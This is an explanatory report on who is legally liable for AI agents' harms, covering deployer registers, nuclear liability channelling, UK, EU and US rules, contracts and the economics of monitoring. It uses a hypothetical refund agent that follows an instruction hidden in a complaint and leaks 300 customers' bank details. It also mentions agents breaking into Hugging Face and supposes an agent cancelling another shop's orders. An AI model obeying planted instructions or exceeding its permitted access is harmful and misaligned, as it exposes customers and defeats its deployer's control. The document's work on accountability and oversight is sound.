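# Legal responsibility of a named deployer and the monitoring of AI agents

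## What does it mean to make one named deployer responsible for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, with little human direction. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from a forum of four British regulators, describes the usual parts: one or more AI models, software that passes data in and out of them, a memory, and tools that let the agent use other programs. For example, an agent can refund a customer for a broken kettle as well as answer questions about it, as a chatbot can.

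An AI agent usually involves several organisations. One company trains the model, another may package it as a product, and a third deploys it for its own customers. When the agent does harm, each can blame the others, which the DRCF calls the "many hands problem". The software has no money of its own, so someone else must bear the loss. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault, if a jury assigns part of the blame to the AI system, either a person or company pays that share or the victim goes without it.

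Naming a deployer is a way to settle responsibility for an AI agent before anything goes wrong. The law, or a register kept under it, would identify the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the agent to work under its own authority. The DRCF's view is that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's existing legal duties, but a general duty to obey the law does not make clear to everyone in advance whose agent it is and who answers for it.

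### A retailer and its refund agent

An online retailer might run an agent that handles refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the complaint against the refund policy, and then pays, refuses, or passes the case to a member of staff. The retailer wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the order and payment systems. The model that reads the messages and makes the decisions belongs to another company, the developer, which runs it on its own computers and charges the retailer for use. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) calls this kind of agent domain-specific, meaning it has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need.

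| | Can change | Can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, including its training and updates | Calls to the model, and the account that made them |
| Deployer (the retailer) | Instructions, tools, access to data, spending limits | The agent's actions in the retailer's systems, and customers' complaints |
| Customer | Only what he or she writes to the agent | The agent's replies, and whether the money arrives |

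*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a method for tracing agents to the people who run them. It addresses the problem that an outsider can watch an agent's behaviour but can't see the account behind it, while the model's vendor can see the account but not what the agent does in the world, so neither can connect the two alone. A customer on a retailer's own website knows where to complain, but a person who receives fifty messages from an unbranded agent does not. A register would be useful to that person even before any question of money arose.

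The retailer is best placed to see what the agent does and has most of the means to control it, but not all. Suppose the developer updates the model, and the agent starts to treat "I might send this back" as a request for a refund. The retailer can see the odd payments, and it can rewrite the instructions or switch the agent off, but it cannot repair the model. The customer is in a weaker position still, and the DRCF notes that people may find it hard to contest an agent's refusal of a refund. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the European Union's AI Act, points out that software providers have sometimes made their users responsible for managing risk, and that this can work badly when responsibility is separated from practical control. The same objection applies to a rule that names the deployer when the fault lies in the model.

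### Four meanings of "responsible"

Calling the retailer responsible may mean that it pays damages, that it owes duties to a regulator, that it or its staff can face criminal penalties, or that it holds a licence which an authority can take away. Damages follow harm, and usually only if somebody claims. Regulatory duties apply from the first day. The DRCF paper describes British data protection rules as requiring traceable logs and meaningful human involvement, and a retailer could neglect both for a year without any customer losing money. Criminal penalties can apply to individual managers, who may lose nothing when the company pays damages. If the retailer loses its licence, the agent stops, and the retailer cannot pay to keep it running.

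The party that compensates victims can be different from the party punished for breaking safety rules. The US Department of Energy, for example, hires contractors to run its nuclear facilities. As the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains, the department may cover these contractors' entire liability after a nuclear incident, so that the federal government ultimately pays the victims. The department can still fine the contractors for safety violations, and their employees and directors can be prosecuted if they break the safety rules "knowingly and willfully".

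Damages also need a standard of fault. Under negligence, the retailer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, for example by launching the agent untested or ignoring many complaints. A careful retailer owes nothing, even to a customer with a real loss. Under strict liability, the retailer's care is no defence, but the customer has to prove that the agent caused the harm.

Recourse is the right of a party that has paid damages to recover some or all of the money from another party that contributed to the harm. A retailer with recourse can make the developer cover part of the damages. Contracts can widen or waive that right, and a small shop that buys access to a large developer's model may have little say in the terms.

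### Degrees of channelling

Lawyers use the term "channelling" for a rule that directs claims or duties to one designated party, regardless of who else contributed to the harm. Such rules can be stronger or weaker, and a hypothetical case with figures helps show the differences.

A fraudster hides an instruction in a complaint, and the refund agent follows it, sending out the bank details of 300 customers. The fraudster takes £60 from each, £18,000 in total, and disappears. A court puts two-thirds of the remaining fault on the retailer, which gave the agent access to details it did not need, and one-third on the developer, whose latest update made the model easier to trick.

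| Rule | Whom the customers can claim from | What the retailer finally bears | If the retailer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive liability | The retailer only | £18,000 | Customers get only what its insurance covers |
| First payer with recourse | The retailer first | £12,000, after recovering £6,000 | Depends on whether the law then allows a claim against the developer |
| Joint liability, with the retailer named in a register | Either company, for the whole sum | £12,000, if each pays its share | The developer pays £18,000 |

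Under exclusive liability, the retailer has the most to lose and the developer pays nothing, even though it partly caused the accident. (The table leaves out any contract the retailer may have agreed that says otherwise.) If the retailer pays first, customers have a simple route to compensation, and the companies dispute their shares afterwards. The third rule hardly changes how much each company pays, but customers know where to start and a regulator knows whom to contact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends something similar for agents that work across several organisations. The parties can assign accountability in advance to roles such as system owner or approver, so that less depends on finding a single culprit afterwards.

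### How nuclear power did it

The clearest case of channelling comes from nuclear power. According to Abraham's *Nuclear Liability*, the American government ran every nuclear facility in the country and bore the liability until 1954. When it let private companies in, investors and suppliers balked at the size of the possible claims, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. American suppliers also wanted to sell in Western Europe without the risk of lawsuits there. In a 1959 report, Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum argued for shielding suppliers completely, because a supplier loses control of its goods after delivery.

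In a 1960 treaty, European governments made the operator of a nuclear installation liable for accidents there. Under the current text, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), victims can claim only against the operator or, where national law allows, its insurer. The operator's liability must ordinarily be at least €700 million per incident. The operator can recover what it pays only from an individual who meant to cause the damage, or where a contract expressly allows it.

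Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, the operator is whoever the public authority designates or recognises as such. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary, adds that this will normally be the licence holder and that courts must accept the authority's choice. The operator is therefore known before any accident, and a register of AI deployers would copy this feature. Liability is strict, partly because negligence is hard to prove in such a complex technology. The same reasoning applies well to AI, where a customer would otherwise have to show what went wrong inside a model.

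The commentary gives two main reasons for channelling liability to the operator. First, if only the operator can face a claim, suppliers need no insurance of their own, and the insurers' limited capacity goes to a single party. Second, channelling spares everyone long lawsuits over who was to blame. Closer supervision is not one of these main reasons, although the commentary says elsewhere that operators are in the best position to ensure the safety of their installations. It states this as a premise and offers no evidence that liability made operators more watchful.

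The American scheme has a similar effect, although it lets victims sue suppliers. The operator's cover still pays, because the U.S. Code's *§ 2014. Definitions* counts among the persons covered "any other person who may be liable". Lawyers call this economic channelling, as opposed to the legal channelling of the Paris Convention. According to the Congressional Research Service, each site carries $500 million of insurance. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a surcharge. No accident has yet exceeded the site's own insurance. The Three Mile Island meltdown of 1979, which produced the most claims, cost about $71 million in damages.

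Critics of both schemes complain that the shielded parties have less reason to take care. Faure and Vanden Borre (2008), in *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, doubt that the treaty's savings in litigation justify the weaker incentives for suppliers, and they prefer the American version because it keeps suppliers liable. That seems to give the American version a little too much credit. If victims can sue a supplier but the damages are paid by someone else's insurance, the supplier is not much more exposed than one nobody can sue, unless the insurer tries to recover the money from it. Abraham records a different reply to the complaint, made in the Harvard report, that operators would buy only from suppliers with the best reputation for safety.

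A retailer can also shop around for a safer model. But the report's central argument, that a supplier gives up control on delivery, fits the refund agent badly because the developer still runs the model and can change it later. The argument fits better when a retailer downloads a model and runs it on its own machines.

### Monitoring, and the limits of the job

Monitoring here means watching an agent after launch and being able to correct, limit or stop it. This relies on logs. *Acting with AI* (2026), which works through liability for agents case by case, calls for a complete record with timestamps: what the user wrote, what the agent answered, which tools it called, its intermediate reasoning, and what changed in the connected systems. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) use "log" more narrowly, for inputs and outputs only, and call the record of reasoning and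 tool use a "decision trace". A retailer that logs only inputs and outputs would know that its agent refused a refund but might not know that the agent had looked up the wrong order.

Monitoring requires people to read the records. For the refund agent, staff would read perhaps fifty randomly chosen conversations a week, and alerts would go off when refunds per hour or the share of refusals jumps. After a serious mistake, someone would review the incident and change the agent to prevent a repeat. Somebody on duty also needs the power to stop the agent, which in practice may mean cutting its access to the payment system.

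The other term, operational design domain, comes from self-driving cars and means the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed or permitted to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, mentions restrictions of place, time of day, environment and type of road. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper 2* gives two examples: a system that works only on a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions, and a slow shuttle that keeps to set routes in town, among pedestrians and cyclists. The car also has to detect when it is leaving its domain. University of York guidance says that it must then reach a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by reaching a condition of minimal risk.

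An agent's domain depends more on permission than on weather. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models, and includes authorisation and privacy limits alongside physical conditions. Its example is a robot that could navigate a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it at certain hours. The refund agent's domain is its permitted tasks, tools, data and spending limits. It may refund orders from the last thirty days, up to £100, to the card used to pay, and it may look up only that customer's order. It passes anything outside those limits to a member of staff, much as a self-driving car pulls over when it leaves its domain.

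Lists of controls tend to mix limits on an agent with ways of monitoring it. *AGL-1* (2026), a governance scheme for companies, puts permitted tools and transaction limits in the same sentence as interrupts and audit trails. A £100 ceiling restricts what the agent can do, while an alert at £100 is a form of monitoring. A rule that staff must approve every refund above £100 also restricts the agent, but it counts as monitoring only if staff look at the case before approving it.

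A law that named the retailer could lead it to monitor the agent more closely or to narrow the agent's job. To monitor more closely, it might read more conversations, investigate more near misses, and cut the time needed to stop a runaway agent from a day to a minute. To narrow the job, it might lower the refund limit to £20, or let the agent report where a parcel is and leave refunds to people. Narrowing the job can be a reasonable response. The University of York guidance says that where developers cannot show that a vehicle is safe enough in its domain, they may need to restrict the domain further. A fall in accidents would be consistent with either response, so a test has to look at the hours of review and the speed of intervention as well as the list of permitted tasks. The retailer could also do both, since an agent that handles only refunds of up to £20 leaves staff much less to watch.

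## Who answers today when an AI agent causes harm?

In Britain, the European Union and the United States, general law already reaches the companies behind an AI agent, but none of the rules in force there picks out one deployer beforehand as the company that answers for it. A retailer answers for its refund agent because it is the business that sold the kettle. The developer may answer too, usually under a different law. The main rules and proposals, as they stand in December 2026, are these:

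| Rule | Status | Points to | Does it require monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British consumer law | In force | Deployer | Not expressly, but the regulator expects it |
| British Consumer Duty (financial firms) | In force | Deployer | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Enacted, applies from December 2027 | Deployer | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Mainly the developer | No, payment only |
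| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Both | No, but poor monitoring would have helped the victim's case |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Both | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Bill | Both | Not expressly, but developers need reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act (US) | Draft | Developer | No, payment only |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Bill | Developer first | No, payment only |
| AI AGENT Act (US) | Bill | Provider of a consumer's agent | Records that the user can review |

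### Britain

British consumer law comes closest to treating the deployer as the responsible party. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces this law, tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. On this reading, a retailer cannot send an unhappy customer to the developer. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

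One of the CMA's examples is a refund agent. Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review its exchanges with customers, especially to check that it has applied the right time limits and amounts. If the agent repeatedly fails to apply the shop's extended returns policy, the business should quickly rewrite the prompts or the workflow. The CMA also wants a person "in the loop" who actively checks the agent's decisions, and it puts most emphasis on acting quickly where an agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable people.

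The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, according to the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The statutes behind it forbid a business to mislead its customers or deny them their rights, but they don't set a number of conversations that it must read. If an agent happened to do neither of these things, a retailer that never checked its work would probably have broken no consumer law. Even if the retailer read fifty conversations a week, it could still be in breach because of one it hadn't read. Monitoring is the regulator's advice on how to avoid a breach, although a company that had ignored the advice would make a poor impression on the CMA if one occurred.

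Financial firms have a firmer duty. The Consumer Duty, a set of Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules in force since 2023, requires them to monitor their customers' outcomes. The DRCF confirms in its March 2026 paper that the duty already covers firms using agentic AI. In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits and gave examples of good and poor practice. A bank that follows the FCA would therefore monitor its agents and limit what they may do.

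Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use people's data. For the refund agent, the controller is normally the retailer, and the developer is often only a "processor" working on the retailer's instructions. The duties to keep traceable logs and involve people in decisions therefore tend to fall on the deployer as well.

All this assumes an agent that works for a business. The regulators have recently turned to agents that work for consumers, such as one that finds a cheap kettle and pays for it. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, outlines how existing legal frameworks apply to these personal agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter from the four regulators telling ministers what they expect of firms that bring such products to market. The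 March paper is expressly not a statement of policy. Its principle that autonomy does not reduce an organisation's duties is also harder to apply to a personal agent. The consumer gives the instructions and the company that sells the agent decides what it can do, so it is less obvious which organisation is meant.

Some in Parliament think the law already puts too much responsibility on deployers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, says large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. The committee argues that deployers often have less power and money than developers and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. It wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. Its report makes 20 recommendations, including due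 diligence duties for developers, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

The committee's point is weaker for agents than for a face-recognition system bought off the shelf, because a retailer chooses its agent's tools and spending limits, and these choices often determine how much damage a bad model can do. The point still holds well enough for faults in the model itself.

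Two other British reviews could move liability towards developers. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, covers the 1987 law that makes producers pay for defective goods. Lawyers still argue over whether that law applies to software supplied without a physical product. The government has also promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", according to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026). The promise is one bullet point in a 166-page budget document, and it leaves open whether ministers have lawsuits or regulatory duties in mind.

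### The European Union

The EU has written the most detailed monitoring duty for deployers but has postponed it. Article 26 of the AI Act applies to organisations that use "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The deployer must assign oversight to competent, trained people with real authority. It must monitor the system according to the instructions of the provider (the Act's term for the developer) and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately. Even if nobody is hurt, a deployer that neglects these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

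These duties were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. AIhub describes the delay of meaningful enforcement as part of a "regulatory retreat".

Even then, Article 26 would probably not cover the refund agent, since refunds are not on the high-risk list. It would apply if the same retailer used an agent to screen applications for warehouse jobs. The duty also has a weakness, because the deployer monitors according to instructions that the provider wrote. If those instructions barely cover what to look for, a deployer can follow them faithfully and still miss a lot. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring providers to collect data on how their systems perform after sale.

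The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. If a company sells a household agent built on another company's model, the injured person may be able to claim from both, because the directive also covers makers of defective components. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control. Writing a few instructions for an agent would hardly count as a substantial modification, but courts have yet to decide when retraining a model would.

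The directive gives victims some help with proof. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that appear after the sale and are caused by its own updates or its failure to supply a safety update. The directive imposes no duty to monitor, but it gives the developer, rather than the deployer, a financial reason to do so.

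The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. An agent that wipes a family's photographs could fall under it. Purely financial loss does not qualify, so the 300 defrauded customers in the earlier example could not claim under it. Most of the harm a refund agent can cause is financial, so the directive matters much less for that agent than its strictness might suggest.

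The European Commission proposed a third law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help victims sue for negligence, but withdrew it in 2025. Under the proposal, if a victim showed that a deployer had failed to monitor a high-risk system as instructed, and certain other conditions held, the court would have presumed that this failure caused the system's harmful output. The deployer could then have tried to rebut the presumption. This would have directly rewarded deployers for keeping good monitoring records, and neither of the two surviving laws offers quite the same reward. Victims must instead rely on the negligence law of each member state.

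### A chatbot's mistake and California's statute

The court decision that lawyers mention most often in this field concerned Air Canada's website chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims body, that it was not liable for information from the chatbot.

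In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$812 including interest and fees. Because the tribunal applied negligence, an airline that had tested its chatbot carefully might have had a defence. *Who Owns the Agent?*, an essay on the case, therefore goes further than the ruling when it concludes that "if it acts on your website, it is your responsibility". The tribunal also did not have to divide blame between the airline and whoever built the chatbot, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

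Courts can also consider claims against an AI system's developer, not just its deployer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued a company whose software screens candidates for employers. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense, because they had handed it part of their hiring. The judge did not find Workday liable. The ruling suggests that a developer takes on more responsibility as its product makes more of the decisions, and AI agents are making more and more of them.

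California has since passed a law that settles the point Air Canada raised. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law applies equally to developers and deployers and does not require either to monitor anything.

It also lets defendants make much of the old argument in other terms, by saying that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that someone else was more at fault. Suppose the refund agent finds a way into another shop's order system and cancels the orders there. The retailer cannot defend itself in a California court by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it may well argue that no reasonable retailer could have foreseen what the agent did. Logs could then hurt the company that kept them, because a near miss recorded last month makes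 this month's accident foreseeable.

### Bills in Congress

American lawmakers have proposed at least four bills that bear on agents, and none has become law. They disagree about whom to hold responsible.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the start of October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and make both operators and developers of agents "criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents" (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

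Operators and developers would face different tests, according to a Chinese-language news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it had no reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against either.

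In law, "recklessly" describes a person who knows of a risk and takes it anyway, and the current hacking statute applies it to people who break into a computer and damage it. If the word is applied to an AI agent, courts must decide whose state of mind counts. The word "knew" matters more for monitoring. A developer that is liable for dangers it should have known about gains nothing by failing to look for them. But if an operator is liable only for what it actually knew, an operator that reads its agent's logs collects evidence against itself, while a careless operator is protected by its ignorance. Courts treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but that rule covers people who suspect something and avoid checking, and simple neglect is usually not enough. A "should have known" test for operators would remove this incentive not to monitor.

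Under the CLAIM Act, a proposal by Representative Lori Trahan, third parties could bring lawsuits against AI developers more easily, as Wu (2026) reported on 7 October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The act leaves out deployers. It is still draft legislation and concerns damages for people harmed by AI systems, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

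The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced in 2025 with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products. The sponsors' announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley), says this will encourage companies to design systems safely before rushing them to market. The bill's text, *AI LEAD Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee), covers developers and deployers in separate sections and adds a "special rule for deployers". Broadly, the developer is the main target. A deployer takes the developer's place if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, or if the victim cannot realistically collect from the developer. Otherwise the deployer can ask to be dismissed from the case.

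This rule is nearly the opposite of holding a named deployer responsible. A retailer that used a refund agent as intended could expect to be dismissed from the lawsuit early, even if it had barely monitored the agent. It might even hesitate to adjust the agent much, because a substantial modification would expose it to liability as a developer. The rule makes sense for a retailer that buys a finished product, but less so for one that assembles the agent itself from a general model and its own payment system. A court might then decide that the retailer was the developer of the whole agent.

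Only one of the four has a register of agents, Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer (AI AGENT) Act. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, after a draft in June, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It concerns "custodial user agents", which act for a consumer on large online platforms, for example by shopping or changing account settings. Under the June draft, companies that offer or operate these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before acting for users (DLA Piper, 2026). Warner's summary of that draft describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents" that could also be used to quickly curtail products that violate consumers' trust (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

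Under the draft, independent bodies certified by the commission would vet the companies, and each agent would carry a link to its human operator's identity, as CyberScoop reported. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* adds that the provider would have to keep real-time records that the user can review, act as a prudent person would, and get the user's specific consent before letting its agent pass authority to other agents. A platform could block any agent that is unregistered or repeatedly enables malicious activity.

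The draft named a responsible company, required records and provided a way to take an agent out of service. But its purpose was to open large platforms to consumers' agents, and its register would not include an agent that a retailer runs on its own website. Users can read the records, but they are unlikely to monitor the agent, because people hand shopping to an agent to avoid following each step. The record-keeping duty would be more effective if someone at the provider also had to read the records.

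### Is ordinary liability law enough?

Hawley's call for new AI rules at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law. Negligence law isn't limited to particular technologies, and judges have applied it to railways and aeroplanes without waiting for special statutes. A company pays when its carelessness has caused harm, so nobody has to predict today what agents will do in two years. In *Moffatt*, even a small tribunal could decide the case without an AI law. Relying on liability also spares small deployers the cost of registering and filing reports for agents that never harm anyone.

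The senators at the hearing replied that the threat of liability is too weak at present. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported their argument that civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced AI would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents. According to 葉, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm pointed to two gaps: hacking laws depend on human intent, which may be missing when an agent breaks in unprompted, and no law requires AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or a hostile group uses them.

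Ohm's first gap, the missing intent, is mainly a problem for prosecutors and for claims under the hacking statute, because a victim can sue for negligence without proving that anyone intended anything. But American and English courts are reluctant to let people recover purely financial losses in negligence from a defendant they had no dealings with. A business that loses a day's sales because somebody else's agent jammed its website may get nothing. Air Canada's customer did not have this difficulty, because he was dealing with the airline directly.

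The reporting gap seems the more serious of the two for oversight. Liability works only if the victim learns that an agent did the damage and whose agent it was. If an unknown agent attacks a server, the server's owner may never find this out, and the deployer then has little to fear from negligence law or a tougher statute.

### How contracts move the loss

The developer and the deployer can agree by contract who finally pays, whatever the law provides. They mostly use three kinds of term. A disclaimer excludes liability for certain losses. A cap limits liability to a sum, often the fees the customer paid over the past twelve months. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses, for example if a third party sues them.

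The earlier case of the stolen bank details, in which the £18,000 loss was split two to one between retailer and developer, illustrates the effect these terms can have. Suppose the customers can claim the whole sum from either company and both can pay. Suppose also that the retailer spends £200 a month on the model, so a twelve-month cap is £2,400.

| Terms between the companies | If the customers sue the retailer | If the customers sue the developer |
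|---|---|---|
| None | Retailer bears £12,000, developer £6,000 | The same |
| Cap of £2,400 on what the developer owes the retailer | Retailer £15,600, developer £2,400 | Retailer £12,000, developer £6,000 |
| Developer disclaims all liability, and retailer indemnifies it | Retailer £18,000 | Retailer £18,000 |
| Developer indemnifies the retailer for all customer claims | Developer £18,000 | Developer £18,000 |

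The cap protects the developer against the retailer but not against the customers, who never signed the contract. The developer therefore does better if the customers sue the retailer, which they will usually do, since they know its name. A law that sent all claims to the retailer first would require customers to do so and, without limits on contract terms, would make caps more valuable to developers.

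Under the third arrangement the retailer bears all the liability, including the developer's share of the fault. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects to this result, which a law can produce without naming the deployer. The last arrangement is attractive to deployers but hard to get. Large AI developers do offer business customers indemnities against copyright claims, a risk they can estimate across all their customers, but it is much harder for them to price the risk of what a retailer's agent might do with its payment system. The law firm Cripps advises deployers to test carefully before they buy and to seek contractual protections, because they remain responsible for an agent that a supplier provides. A supermarket chain can negotiate those protections more easily than a small shop.

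Some laws limit such terms. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a court refuse to enforce an unreasonable disclaimer in a company's standard terms, although the Act may not cover a contract governed by foreign law. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. The AI LEAD Act's section on "unconscionable liability limitations" would stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. If Congress passed the bill, the cap in the second row might become unenforceable.

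Contracts can shift who pays compensation far more easily than they can shift who answers to a regulator. If the refund agent misleads customers, the CMA can still investigate and fine the retailer, whatever the developer has promised to pay, and an English court may refuse to enforce an indemnity against the fine. Once Article 26 applies, the deployer can hire the developer to do the monitoring, but it cannot sign away its duty to keep logs or suspend a dangerous system, and it must still answer to the authority.

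## Why would liability make a deployer monitor its agents?

A company that has to pay for the harm its agent does can save money by preventing some of it. It will pay staff to read conversations as long as another dollar of their time saves more than a dollar in damages. Even without liability, a retailer would watch for refunds that are too generous, because it loses that money itself. Liability matters when the loss falls on someone else, such as when the agent refuses a valid claim or sends a customer's bank details to a stranger.

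### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who helped found the economic study of accident law around 1970, proposed that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If one company can prevent an accident for $10 and another for $100, society saves $90 by leaving the job to the first, and making that company pay for the accident gives it a reason to act. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, argued on this basis for a form of strict liability. A court would decide only which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on that comparison, not whether anyone had been careless. That party would pay for the accident and would decide for itself how much to spend on prevention.

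Who can prevent a refund agent's mistakes at the lowest cost depends on what went wrong. If the agent applies last year's returns policy, the retailer can correct the instructions in ten minutes. If the model follows instructions hidden in complaints, the developer can retrain it once for all its customers, while each retailer would have to build its own filter. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, considers the developer generally best placed to prevent harm, since it chooses the training data and safeguards and can spread their cost through its prices. This is convincing for faults in the model, but a developer that cannot see the retailer's orders cannot easily tell a wrong refusal from a right one.

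Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, points out that Calabresi's idea assumes either party could have prevented the accident alone. But often both can help. Better training reduces an agent's mistakes, checking catches some of the rest, and the cheapest approach combines the two. The law then has to give both companies a reason to spend money on prevention.

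### Care and activity

In Shavell's basic model, a company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, the total cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this sum.

Suppose an unmonitored refund agent causes other people an expected $60,000 of harm a month. (All the figures for the agent are invented.) Monitoring costs $15,000 a month and prevents 80% of the harm, leaving $12,000. The total cost falls from $60,000 to $27,000, so monitoring is worth having.

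Under strict liability, the retailer bears 60 if it does not monitor and 27 if it does. Under negligence, if the court regards monitoring as reasonable care, the retailer bears 60 if it does not monitor and 15 if it does. It therefore monitors under both rules. The retailer pays for the remaining harm of 12 under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence.

That difference affects how much the company uses its agent. Shavell (1980) uses taxis as an example in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers owe nothing for the accidents that still happen, so fares do not include the cost of those accidents, and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, drivers raise their fares by the expected losses and carry fewer passengers. For an AI agent, "activity" would mean the number of cases it handles and the range of things it may do. A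 retailer has a reason to consider both under strict liability, but little reason to do so under negligence if it is already careful.

Negligence also works poorly for precautions that a court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror (Shavell's example). A court can find out whether a retailer paid someone to read fifty conversations a week, but it can hardly tell whether that person read them attentively. Under strict liability the court does not need to know, because the retailer pays for any harm the reader fails to catch.

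Uncertainty about the legal standard has the opposite effect. When courts make mistakes in judging care, companies tend to take more care than is worthwhile, because a little extra is cheap protection against a wrong finding of negligence. Courts have almost never had to decide what counts as reasonable monitoring of an AI agent, so for some years negligence liability could lead to too much checking, or at least too much documentation of it.

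Liability might be unnecessary if customers knew which shops were careless and avoided them. Shavell's 1980 article discusses restaurants and food poisoning. If diners knew the risk at each restaurant, a dirty one would lose their business. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant can't charge more for being cleaner, so it doesn't spend more on hygiene. Similarly, someone buying a kettle doesn't know how often the shop's agent wrongly refuses refunds. Strangers harmed by the agent can't take their business elsewhere because they were never customers.

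### When several companies each pay a share

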